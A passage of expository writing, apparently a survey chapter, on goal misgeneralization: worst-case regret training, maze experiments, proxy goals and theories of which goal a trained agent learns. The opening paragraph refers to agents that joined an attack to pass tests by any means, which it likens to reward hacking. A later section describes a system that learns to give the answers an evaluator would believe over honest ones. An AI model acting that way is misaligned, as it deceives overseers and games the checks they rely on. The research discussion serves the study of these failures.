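The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. If training rewarded agents for passing tests by any means, the agents had the goal that training rewarded, and the failure was closer to reward hacking than to goal misgeneralization. The investigators also could not experiment on the model behind the other 95% or so of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They therefore could not test whether a fresh copy would still join the attack if told that nobody would check how it obtained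 its answer.

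## Does training against the worst case guarantee the intended goal?

It is hard to find out afterwards why a system failed, so preventing the failure during training would be better than diagnosing it. Ordinary training favors policies with a high average return, which rare levels hardly affect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study training that instead favors policies whose regret is low even in the levels where they do worst. They prove that this prevents goal misgeneralization under certain conditions, and they tested it in three maze games.

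### When a level separates two goals

The theory classifies levels by how much return under the intended goal R an agent can lose by pursuing the proxy goal R′. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for R′ there is also optimal for R, so training on it gives no reason to prefer R. A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for R′ falls more than C short of the best possible return under R. A level where pursuing R′ can reduce return under R, but never by more than C, belongs to neither class.

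Moving the reward does not always make a level distinguishing. If walls cut a mouse off from its cheese, every policy gets 0 under R, so a policy that pursues R′ does as well under R as any other.

In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, a fraction α of the training levels and a larger fraction β of the deployment levels are C-distinguishing. The rest are non-distinguishing. In the hundred-level example, with success worth 1, α is 0, β is 0.6 and C can be any number below 1. The dangerous case is when α is tiny and β is close to 1, because a system pursuing the proxy goal then loses almost no reward in training but a great deal after deployment.

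### A high average return permits the wrong goal

Training rarely finds a perfect policy, so the theory assumes only that it produces one whose average training return is within ε of the best, where returns lie between 0 and 1. By Theorem 1, if α is at most ε, at least one policy within this tolerance is optimal for the proxy goal on the deployment distribution and falls more than β × C short of the best return under the intended goal.

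The proof constructs such a policy. The policy pursues R′ perfectly in every level, and in the distinguishing levels it does so in a way that falls short on R by more than C. In the non-distinguishing levels it is also optimal for R, so all of its training shortfall comes from the distinguishing levels and is at most α.

Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing (α = 0.01), every deployment level is (β = 1), C is 0.9 and the tolerance is 0.02. The policy loses at most 0.01 in training, which is within the tolerance, but more than 0.9 after deployment.

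This policy would be excluded if a large enough proportion α of the training levels were distinguishing levels, though the paper does not calculate that proportion. The policy loses more than C in each distinguishing level, so its training shortfall is more than α × C. This shortfall exceeds the tolerance ε once α reaches ε / C, which is about 0.022 with these numbers.

Theorem 1 shows that training may produce a policy with the wrong goal, not that it will. The same arithmetic permits an incompetent policy, because one that is perfect in the ordinary levels but stalls in every distinguishing level also loses at most 0.01 in training.

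### A low worst-case regret excludes it

The alternative method adds an *adversary*, a program that selects the levels on which the current policy has the highest regret. The policy trains on those levels until its regret there falls, then the adversary selects others. The objective is *minimax expected regret*, which means minimizing the highest regret that any selection of levels could produce.

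By Theorem 2, if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, then its return on the deployment distribution is within ε of the best possible, for any α. The proof has three steps.

1. The adversary could have selected the deployment distribution, so the policy's regret there is no higher than its worst-case regret.
2. Its worst-case regret is at most ε above the lowest that any policy could achieve.
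3. That lowest value is 0, because a policy that can see which level it is in can act optimally in every one.

With a tolerance of 0.02, this rules out the policy from the previous example, whose regret is above 0.9 in every distinguishing level.

An imperfect adversary gives a weaker guarantee. If it always selects levels whose regret is within η of the worst, the deployment shortfall is at most ε + η, or 0.07 when ε is 0.02 and η is 0.05. If it misses the distinguishing levels, η can be close to 1, and the bound then guarantees almost nothing.

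The simple transfer bound for regret would not help here, because its term for the change of distribution is at least 0.99 when α = 0.01 and β = 1. Theorem 2 has no such term because the worst case covers every distribution over the available levels.

### The guarantee does not separate the two failures

Theorem 2 still bounds shortfall. None of the three steps in the argument uses the proxy goal R′. The theorem excludes wrong goals by excluding every large shortfall, including those caused by incompetence.

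In the hundred-level example, suppose that 1% of the training levels now resemble the 60 changed ones, and that the proxy and broken policies behave in those training levels as they did before.

| Policy | Average regret in training | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0 | 0 |
| Proxy | 0.01 | 1 |
| Broken | 0.01 | 1 |

An adversary would select the changed levels for both faulty policies. Training on them would teach one policy to look for the coin and the other to cope with the new background. The method has the advantage that nobody would need to know which policy had which fault. But if training stops while the worst-case regret is still high, nobody can tell from the regret alone what is wrong.

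Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse of Theorem 2: if a policy comes within ε of the best return on every distribution, its worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum. So the objective amounts to doing well on every distribution, which a policy can do without having exactly the intended goal. The mouse in the earlier example visits the corner before fetching the cheese, and gets about 0.97 instead of 0.99. Its regret is just under 0.02, so it would meet a tolerance of 0.02 in any maze where the detour is that short.

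Whether a shortfall of 0.02 is harmless depends on the scale. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that regret does not separate harmful outcomes from those that are less than ideal but harmless. They propose two other reference points. The *baseline value* is the return if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* is the return from a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want, such as a world whose contents are arranged at random.

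Suppose the best return is 1, the baseline value is 0.99 and the orthogonal value is 0.97. An agent with a return of 0.98 has a regret of only 0.02, but the outcome is worse than it would have been without the agent, and halfway to the orthogonal value. Comparing returns with the baseline and orthogonal values is a better way to measure harm than regret, but no better for identifying the cause of the harm. In the hundred-level example, nobody collects a coin without an agent, so the baseline is 0. The proxy and broken policies both return 0.4, so they count as equally beneficial.

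### The maze experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated mouse in mazes of 13 × 13 squares. In *Cheese in the Corner*, the intended goal is the cheese and the proxy goal is the top left corner. In *Cheese on a Dish*, the proxy goal is the dish. In *Keys and Chests*, the mouse earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The proxy goal also gives reward for the keys themselves.

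They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison, and tested each trained policy on distinguishing levels. The ordinary method, *domain randomization*, draws every training level from the same fixed distribution. The last column shows roughly how common distinguishing levels had to be before domain randomization stopped producing goal misgeneralization.

| Game | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
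|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

In CoinRun, 2% had been enough to greatly reduce the problem, so the share needed evidently varies from game to game.

Training for longer helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish with α = 0.001, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. This fits Theorem 1, since longer training should reduce the tolerance. For smaller values of α, even 1.5 billion steps did not make it as robust as most of the adversarial methods were after 200 million.

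The researchers compared domain randomization with two adversarial methods. *Robust prioritized level replay* samples levels from the same distribution, stores those with the highest regret and trains on them repeatedly. *ACCEL* also makes altered copies of stored levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL could move walls or the mouse's starting position, but it could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. It could still make more distinguishing levels from any that had already been sampled.

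Both methods need each level's regret, which depends on the best possible return on that level. The researchers either calculated regret exactly, which is feasible only in simple games, or estimated it as the highest return the agent had ever achieved on that level minus its current average return there.

In Cheese in the Corner, every adversarial method generalized correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some needed fewer. ACCEL with exact regret remained robust in all three games at every α above 0. This is impressive at the lowest setting, where domain randomization would sample only about 16 distinguishing levels out of roughly 1.6 million (a rough calculation from the published training settings). Level replay with estimated regret was the least robust adversarial method.

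The regret estimate failed badly in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse with it than domain randomization did. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely gets a high return there by luck. Suppose the best possible result is three chests, but the agent has never opened more than one and opens one on average. Ignoring delays, its true regret is 2, but its estimated regret is 0, so the adversary's objective does not favor selecting that level.

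The same problem arises in the hundred-level example. Unless the proxy policy reaches a moved coin by chance, its highest and average returns on a changed level are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0. The same is true of the broken policy.

### How the researchers identified a failure of goal

A low return on distinguishing levels could have come from either failure, so the researchers also measured return on ordinary levels and return under the proxy goal. Almost all the policies did well on ordinary levels. The exception was Keys and Chests with α = 1, where the agent had never trained on an ordinary level.

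The mouse earned a point of proxy return for first reaching the corner in one game and for reaching the dish in another, but training never used these scores. A high score is good evidence that the mouse could still find its way through a maze.

The evidence from Keys and Chests is weaker. The researchers recorded the average number of keys the mouse carried. Carrying more than three keys is pointless with only three chests, so a high average suggests that the mouse overvalues keys. But a mouse that had forgotten how to find chests would also accumulate keys.

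Another of their experiments shows why the measurements are necessary. They replaced regret with return, so the adversary selected the levels where the policy scored lowest. In Cheese in the Corner, for most values of α, about 80% of the levels the adversary stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly drawn ordinary levels. The resulting agents did badly even on ordinary levels, which suggests that they lacked competence.

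The paper's theorem nevertheless states that this objective is susceptible to goal misgeneralization. The proof constructs a policy with a low return but never shows that the policy pursues R′, so the same proof would work equally well for capability misgeneralization.

### What the guarantee requires

Theorem 2 assumes that the policy can see everything relevant about a level. Suppose that in some levels the coin is behind one of two closed doors, and opening either door ends the run. Then no policy can get its worst-case regret below 0.5. A policy that also ran past a plainly visible coin half the time would have the same worst-case regret, so minimizing worst-case regret would not correct that behavior. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) identify this problem in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. Once the policy reaches the lowest achievable worst-case regret,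 the adversary keeps selecting levels on which the policy cannot improve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that refining the objective in a similar way to that paper could solve the problem.

The reward also has to be correct in the distinguishing levels, which may be exactly the unusual cases its designers did not think about. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, drop this requirement. They start from an imperfect written reward and a trusted *reference policy*, and assume only that the written reward has correlation r with the true one in the situations the reference policy visits. They look for the policy that does best under the least favourable true reward consistent with that assumption.

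Let P be the new policy's average written reward, scaled so that the reference policy averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Let D be the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the reference policy's. With the true reward on a similar scale, the improvement in true reward is at least

r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²).

If P = 1 and D = 2, this is 0.2 for r = 0.8 but about −0.37 for r = 0.5, which does not guarantee any improvement.

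The result applies only to policies that never do anything the reference policy never does. In the hundred-level example, a reference policy from the original training levels has never ended a run at a moved coin or at the end of a level with no coin there. An agent that avoided both would wait at the start of every changed level, as the broken policy does.

Even with a correct reward, the adversary has to find the levels that matter, and this gets harder as environments grow. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) studied mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the only route, so the agent must first fetch a key. Mazes that require the key are rare among random ones, much as distinguishing levels are. Methods that rely on random sampling did much worse than a trained level generator when the training mazes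 grew from 13 × 13 to 21 × 21 squares. The generator builds each maze as the agent explores it, and training with it takes about four times as long.

Mead and colleagues also propose a better estimate of regret that uses the agent's own predictions of future reward, so it works even if the agent has never achieved a high return. If the agent predicts 0.3 at the start and 0.8 halfway through, then ends with nothing, a better policy could presumably have got 0.8 from that halfway point, so the regret is at least about 0.5. This might work well on an agent like the one in CoinRun, whose critic predicted a high reward near the final wall whether or not a coin was there.

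However, overoptimistic predictions can also make impossible levels look promising, so the method gives a score of 0 to any level the agent has never solved. If the agent always runs past a moved coin, the levels where the coin has moved also score 0. The paper does not test for goal misgeneralization, so it is unclear how much this would matter.

At a minimum, the levels available for training must include some distinguishing levels. If nobody can build a level with a moved coin, all three policies in the hundred-level example may have a worst-case regret of 0. With α = 0, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization only when the researchers let it alter the features that separate the two goals, such as the position of the cheese. They had to know that the cheese might move, but didn't need to know that the mouse would prefer the corner.

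Language models are usually trained on a fixed set of sources, which makes this requirement harder to meet. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an algorithm that concentrates on whichever source currently has the largest loss. This protects against neglecting a whole source, but not against a proxy goal that works equally well on all of them. It also doesn't reveal rare prompts within a source that would distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. If these prompts make up 1% of a source, failing on all of them adds at most 0.01 to that source's average 0-1 loss.

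When several goals fit the training, the one a network learns depends on which features it learns most readily. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed this in Cheese on a Dish by varying how many times the mouse's input encoded the dish's position. When the input encoded it once, as it did the cheese's position, every method was fairly robust. Extra copies made domain randomization much more likely to produce a mouse that pursued the dish, but had little effect on the adversarial methods.

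Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined such tendencies on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, some with one target and others with two in succession. They then let each agent choose between 276 pairs of objects, most of which it had never seen together. A single score for each object, specific to each agent, predicted which object that agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing.

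Shape generally influenced these choices more than colour. Preferences learned in the first stage of training also persisted through the second, even for features that the second target lacked. An adversary introduced late in training would therefore have to overcome earlier preferences, and it could penalize them only in levels where they lowered the return.

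## What would a theory of the learned goal have to contain?

Worst-case training can limit how much reward a system loses, but it does not constrain the system's goal. Constraining the goal would take a different kind of theorem, which researchers have yet to prove for neural networks. It might have this form:

**With probability at least 1 − δ, training produces a policy that has a regret of at most ε, measured by one goal g from the set G, on every distribution in the set D.**

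Here G is a small set of goals and D is a set of distributions the system may face, both stated in advance, and δ and ε are small numbers. In other words, training almost always produces a system that competently pursues one of a few named goals and keeps pursuing it when conditions change in the stated ways.

The choice of G determines what the theorem excludes. In the hundred-level example, let ε be 0.06 and let D contain only the 100 test levels. As before, R is the goal of reaching the coin, R′ is the goal of reaching the right-hand end, and R″ is the strange goal of going to the coin on familiar backgrounds and staying put on new ones.

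| Goals in G | Policies the theorem allows |
|---|---|
| R | Intended |
| R and R′ | Intended, proxy |
| R, R′ and R″ | Intended, proxy, broken |

With R alone, this is an ordinary guarantee of low regret, which excludes both failures without distinguishing them. Adding R′ makes it exclude only the broken policy. If we had such a theorem and measured a regret of 0.6 by the intended goal, we could conclude that the system was competently pursuing the right-hand end, a conclusion that no bound on expected loss supports.

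The conclusion would still be only about behaviour. A planner that seeks the coin but cannot recognise it in a new place would also be consistent with the theorem, because it produces the same proxy policy.

### Which goals to include

The theorem is trivial if G contains every possible goal, because every policy perfectly achieves some goal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest excluding goals that refer to a policy's own actions, which removes the most obvious problem cases but not R″. Fixing G before training is a better safeguard, because nobody can then tailor a goal to the resulting policy.

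G must be small enough that an incompetent policy is unlikely to have low regret under any goal in it. Suppose such a policy succeeds in the 40 familiar levels and picks one of the three destinations at random in each of the 60 changed levels. To have a regret of at most 0.06 under a given goal, it must match that goal's choice in at least 54 of the 60, which has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻²⁰. Even if G contained a million goals, the probability of matching any of them this closely would be at most about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. But if G contained a goal for each of the 3⁶⁰ ways to assign destinations to the changed levels, the random policy would always match one.

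The size of the set of candidate goals is therefore a minor problem when incompetence is random. But the broken policy fails in a regular way, so one badly chosen goal, R″, is enough to make it count as competent. The mathematics gives no basis for excluding R″, so someone has to judge that staying put on new backgrounds is not a plausible goal.

Easy goals are also a problem, since almost any policy, including both faulty ones, has low regret under a goal like "do not stop at a moved coin". The theorem therefore needs a measure of competence that accounts for difficulty without referring to the intended goal. One option is to admit a goal only if a random policy has high regret under it. R′ passes this test because a policy that chooses destinations at random has a regret of 0.6 under it. R″ also passes, so the test does not replace the judgement about plausibility.

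A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues shows a further difficulty. If an agent's choices affect a final result only through an intermediate one, then by their measure the agent is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate result as towards the final one, provided we consider every utility function over each. For example, an agent that needs a key to open a chest may look just as much like an agent that wants keys as one that wants to open chests. If G contains both goals, the theorem could hold while leaving open which of them the agent would pursue when the two require different actions.

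### Which changes to allow

The set D matters because goals that agree on one distribution may disagree on another. The theorem requires a single goal to fit the policy on every distribution in D. A weaker theorem that let the goal vary with the distribution would allow a system that seeks coins in daylight levels and the right-hand end in night levels, because some goal fits the policy on each distribution taken alone.

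The theorem would be false if D contained every possible distribution, because no system is competent on levels in which the screen shows only noise. If D contained only the training distribution, R and R′ would fit equally well and the theorem would be useless.

### Why the theorem needs a link to training

A theorem about the learned goal also has to explain why training would produce one goal rather than another. The impossibility result of Friedl and colleagues applies whenever the training method may output any agent that is optimal in training. So a theorem can exclude a proxy that works perfectly in training only by using some fact about which optimal agents the method tends to produce.

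Friedl and colleagues also prove a case in which the reward alone determines which goal is learned. An AI system answers questions, and an evaluator rewards the answers it believes are true. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a pattern the system can learn, every system capable enough to be optimal will give the answers the evaluator would believe, because honest answers sometimes earn less. Without such mistakes, both kinds of answer earn the same reward in training, so the reward cannot select between the two goals.

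### Predicting a system whose goal is known

Bellot and colleagues ask how much an observer can predict about an AI system in a new environment after watching it in an old one. They assume that the system has a *world model*, a representation of how events cause one another, and chooses whatever this model rates highest. They also assume that the world model is *grounded*, meaning that it gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision in the training environment, though it may be wrong about other environments.

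Many world models can fit the same training data, and the best decision after a change may differ between them. For two decisions d and d*, the *preference gap* is the utility the system expects from d minus the utility it expects from d*. Utilities run from 0 to 1, so the gap lies between −1 and 1. If the gap is positive under every world model that fits the data, the observer can be sure the system will not choose d*. Bellot and colleagues call a system *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision in this way, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

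Their Theorem 1 covers changes that force some feature of the environment to take a fixed value z. Let c be what the system observes, and let q_d be the probability in training that c and z occur together when the system takes decision d. Let m_d be q_d times the average utility in those cases, and u_d the probability that the feature has some value other than z. The system is weakly predictable if and only if, for some pair of decisions d and d\*,

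m_d / (q_d + u_d)

is greater than

(m_d\* + u_d\*) / (q_d\* + u_d\*).

The first expression is the lowest utility the system could expect from d after the change, and the second is the highest it could expect from d*. If the first exceeds the second, the observer can rule out d*. This is easier when the value z was common in training, because the data then cover most of what will happen.

### The medical example

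Bellot and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an AI system that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. A patient's blood pressure also affects recovery. There are five equally common types of patient.

| Type | Blood pressure in training | Recovers with A | Recovers with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Improved | Yes | No |
| 2 | Not improved | Yes | No |
| 3 | Not improved | No | Yes |
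| 4 | Improved | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Not improved | No | No |

In training, A works for 60% of patients and B for 40%. The hospital then wants to use the system for people who also take a second drug, which improves blood pressure in all of them. An observer might expect the system to keep preferring A.

The observer cannot be sure of this. The second drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients. All of them recover with A, and half recover with B. For the other 60%, the training data do not show how either treatment works once their blood pressure has improved. The system's predicted recovery rate across all patients may therefore be anywhere from 40% to 100% for A, and from 20% to 80% for B.

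Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit the training data exactly. Under one, A helps 80% of the new patients and B helps 20%. Under the other, A helps 40% and B helps 80%. The worst-case gap in favour of A is 0.4 − 0.8, or −0.4, and the worst-case gap in favour of B is 0.2 − 1, or −0.8. Neither gap is positive, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

The prediction would succeed with more relevant data. Suppose 90% of patients in training had improved blood pressure, and patients who both had improved blood pressure and recovered made up 80% of those given A but only 20% of those given B. The system must then expect A to help at least 80% of patients and B to help at most 30%, which includes the 10% whose outcomes are unknown. The worst-case gap is 50 percentage points, so the observer can rule out B.

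These results assume a system that responds to any difference in expected utility. Bellot and colleagues relax this by requiring the gap to exceed a chosen margin, so with a margin of 0.6, a gap of 0.5 is no longer enough. They also let the world model be slightly wrong about the training environment. If its probabilities can be off by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the worst-case gaps in the original example fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88.

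### When nobody specifies the change

Theorem 3 shows that an observer who knows which features of the environment will change, but not how they will change, cannot rule anything out. The worst-case gap is −1 for every pair of decisions, whatever the training data. This is the strongest reason for any theorem about goals to specify a set of changes.

Partial information can narrow the range. Suppose the hospital wants to use the system for older patients and knows only that the share with the relevant blood pressure will rise from 40% to 90%. The worst-case gaps for patients with that blood pressure are then no lower than −0.55 in favour of A and −1 in favour of B. Observing a system in several environments, with different features held fixed, also narrows the range.

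We can apply Theorem 1 to a game like CoinRun. Suppose the coin is moved away from the right-hand end in a fraction p of the training levels, the agent can see where the coin is, and its goal is the coin. The designers then force the coin away from the right-hand end in every level. The lowest value the agent could expect from going to the coin is p, and the highest it could expect from going to the right-hand end is 1 − p. The gap is 2p − 1, so we can rule out the agent going to the right-hand end only if more than half the training levels had moved coins.

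In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, 2% was enough to greatly reduce the problem. The theorem requires so much more because it covers every world model that fits, including one in which a coin becomes worthless if the designers move it by force. An agent with that belief would run past the coin without having a wrong goal.

### When the system may have a proxy goal

So far, the observer has known the system's goal. Bellot and colleagues also consider a medical AI whose goal is its own notion of health, Y\*, instead of the biomarker Y that its designers chose. They assume that when Y indicates health in training, Y\* does too with probability at least α, for each treatment and blood pressure level.

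The 40% of patients who recover with A and have the improved blood pressure then contribute at least α × 0.4 to the value the system expects from A. For B, the corresponding figure is α × 0.2. The bounds are

- gap in favour of A ≥ α × 0.4 − 1,
- gap in favour of B ≥ α × 0.2 − 1.

| What the observer knows about the goal | Worst case for A | Worst case for B |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is the biomarker | −0.4 | −0.8 |
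| The proxy agrees with it, α = 0.9 | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Nothing, α = 0 | −1 | −1 |

The rows are not quite comparable, because the proxy bounds come from a looser formula. With α = 1, that formula gives −0.6 and −0.8, while the first row has −0.4 and −0.8. The assumption covers only patients whose biomarker indicates health. The system can still count unhealthy patients as healthy, so its expected value for B can be as high as 1.

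Most of the drop from −0.4 to −0.64 therefore has little to do with the 10% disagreement. If we also assume that the proxy agrees with probability 0.9 when the biomarker indicates *poor* health, the highest value for B falls to 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.6, or 0.82. The worst-case gap for A is then 0.36 − 0.82, or −0.46. (This last calculation is original.)

Friedl and colleagues object that Bellot and colleagues consider only proxies that remain correlated with the true objective when the distribution changes. Bellot and colleagues had, in effect, already answered that they don't need to know how the proxy and the true objective are related in the new environment, because the bounds include that uncertainty. The arithmetic in this example supports them, since it uses agreement only among training patients. The objection still has force in practice, because someone has to supply α and nobody can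 observe a system's internal notion of health to measure it.

For the missing theorem, this work provides a precise way to state the change of distribution and calculate its consequences. It assumes competence instead of proving it, and does not explain how training would lead to one value of α rather than another. Its world models also exclude feedback loops, and its guarantees assume unlimited data.

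### Which proxies does training favour?

Langosco and colleagues informally suggest two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, since otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of actions. A proxy must also correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. Almost any realistic task meets both conditions, so whether an agent learns the proxy depends mostly on the inductive biases of the network and the training method.

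"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" predicts that agents will favour proxies that depend on simpler features than the intended goal does. Consistent with this, one of its maze experiments trained agents with the cheese at a random place inside a region in the upper right corner, and varied the size of the region. With a larger region, going to the corner no longer found the cheese every time, but the agents continued to rely on location until the region was quite large, so an easy proxy can evidently persist despite some evidence against it in training.

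They also expect agents to favour *denser* proxies, which provide something to aim for more often. In their keys-and-chests game, the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When they tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it usually collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of a run trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys in the corner of the screen.

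A learner may have good reason to prefer a denser goal. Langosco and colleagues cite work by Singh and others, which found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward if they train on a proxy reward instead.

These conjectures are plausible, but they don't yet predict much. Which features are simple depends on the network, and it is easy to call a feature simple after an agent has learned it. In the maze experiments described earlier, the agent trained by Langosco and colleagues relied more on colour than on shape, while Brown and Young's agents generally relied more on shape, even though both groups trained networks on images of mazes with the same algorithm. A useful theory would have to predict this difference. Langosco and colleagues leave open which proxies agents are most likely to learn.

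They relate the problem to *underspecification*, a term from a 2020 paper by D'Amour and others. A deep network can learn many patterns that explain its training data equally well, so its developers may have to supply further information to get the one they want. This identifies the gap in the theory but doesn't fill it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that filling it requires understanding how training data shape a network's internal structure and how that structure determines behaviour on new data. They point out that most alignment techniques work by changing the training data, and therefore depend on both steps.

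### A theory of when simple policies win

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) makes part of this account mathematical. It extends *singular learning theory*, which studies Bayesian inference in models such as neural networks, from prediction to reinforcement learning. The earlier formula, which weighs a solution's loss against its complexity, still holds when regret replaces loss and runs replace examples.

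The measure of complexity is the *local learning coefficient*. Roughly, it is lower when more of the nearby settings of the network's weights do almost as well.

A simpler policy with higher regret can again win at first and lose later. The change comes at the number of runs n\* for which

n\* / log n\* = difference in complexity / difference in regret.

We can use this to estimate how long a proxy goal would last. Suppose a fraction α of the training levels, as in the maze experiments, are distinguishing, and pursuing the proxy adds 0.5 to regret in each of them. The difference in regret is then 0.5 × α. If the difference in complexity is 200, the proxy policy stays ahead for about 250,000 runs when α = 0.02 and about 3 million when α = 0.002. When α = 0, it never falls behind. The regret per level and the values of α are invented, but the complexity difference is close to one that Elliott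 and colleagues measured.

They trained a simulated mouse on an open grid with 11 × 11 free squares. In some episodes the cheese was in the top left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. In the setting they studied most closely, the cheese could be anywhere in 60% of episodes. The mouse typically learned in three stages:

| Stage | What the mouse did | Average complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was | 28 |
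| 2 | Headed for the top left corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on a shortest route | 126 |
| 3 | Took a shortest route to the cheese | 329 |

Averaged over 25 training runs, regret stayed roughly level within each stage and dropped sharply between stages, while complexity rose sharply, as the theory predicts. If training had stopped in the second stage, the mouse would have competently gone to the corner.

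Elliott and colleagues argue that a change of stage during training can replace an agent's underlying method. This conflicts with the common view that an early agent is an unfinished version of the final one, which further training refines. If they are right, a developer who sees a competent agent with moderate regret cannot assume that it already has the right goal and needs only more skill.

The stages also depended on the discount factor γ, which has no obvious connection with the goal. When the researchers gave later rewards nearly full weight (γ = 0.99) and let the cheese be anywhere in 60% or 70% of episodes, the mice went directly from the first stage to the third. With a smaller γ, short routes earn noticeably more than long ones, which gives the mouse more reason to stop wandering up and left at random.

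This is the closest thing to a proved link between training and the learned policy, but it has large gaps. The theorem concerns an idealised form of Bayesian updating, and Elliott and colleagues say that nobody has established how this updating relates to ordinary gradient-based training. The theorem also assumes that no run can earn more than the best expected return from its starting point. That holds if actions have deterministic results and the network can represent an optimal policy, but it fails in a game of chance, where a lucky run can earn more. For a policy that is only locally optimal, such as one that pursues a proxy, a further condition needs checking.

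A more basic limitation here is that the formula ranks *policies*, not goals. The mouse in the first stage ignores its own position and the cheese's, so it hardly counts as a competent pursuer of anything, yet the theory explains its success in the same way as that of the corner-seeking mouse in the second stage. In the hundred-level example, the broken policy might be simpler for some network than either the intended policy or the proxy policy, and the theory would then predict lost competence. A theorem about goals would require showing that the simple policies with low training regret are also competent, by some goal in G, on new distributions.

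### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young take a more empirical approach and try to predict what an agent will pursue in new situations from a description of its training alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, represents an agent by ten numbers, one for each colour or shape in their mazes, although the networks have 4.8 million parameters. These numbers determine each object's value, and the agent goes to an object with probability proportional to e^value. Reaching neither object is a third outcome, with a value of 0.

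The method then simulates training. Each stage raises the value of the target object to a fixed level and divides the increase among the target's features. More *salient* features, the ones the network learns most readily, get larger shares.

Suppose, for example, that the fixed level is 5, every feature starts at 0, and shape gets four times the share that colour gets. Training on a red cross then gives "cross" a value of 4 and "red" a value of 1. The agent would choose a blue cross over a red ring at odds of about 20 to 1.

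Suppose a second stage trains the same agent on red rings. A red ring already has a value of 1 because it is red, so its value has to rise by only 4. "Ring" gets 3.2 of this and "red" gets 0.8, which brings "red" to 1.8. "Cross" keeps its value of 4, since no cross appeared in the second stage. The agent would choose a blue cross about twice as often as a blue ring, although the ring was its most recent target.

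Brown and Young observed these effects in real agents. They found that early preferences persisted, that a feature shared by both targets became stronger, and that its presence held back the value of the new feature. A developer who looked only at the last stage of training would miss these effects.

They fitted the method to 298 agents from 190 training histories, using 57 settings common to all the agents. It predicted the agents' choices better than several variants, including one that considered only the last stage of training. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A variant that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents.

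This simple model supplies several parts of the missing theorem. The set of goals is small and fixed in advance, the new situations are listed as pairs of objects, and the link from training to preferences makes testable predictions. The evidence is limited to one kind of network, one algorithm and simple mazes. Adding up the values of colours and shapes is natural in these mazes, but few goals elsewhere divide so neatly into features.

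The method also doesn't measure competence separately. An agent may reach neither object within 200 steps because it values neither or because it gets lost, and the model represents both cases as low values. An agent that got lost whenever it saw an unfamiliar colour would therefore look like one that disliked the colour.

The study also doesn't provide the probability 1 − δ that the theorem requires, because Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, the number that fixes chance events such as the starting weights. They argue that the large number of similar training histories partly makes up for this. But measuring how often the same training leads to a different goal would require repeating it with many different seeds.
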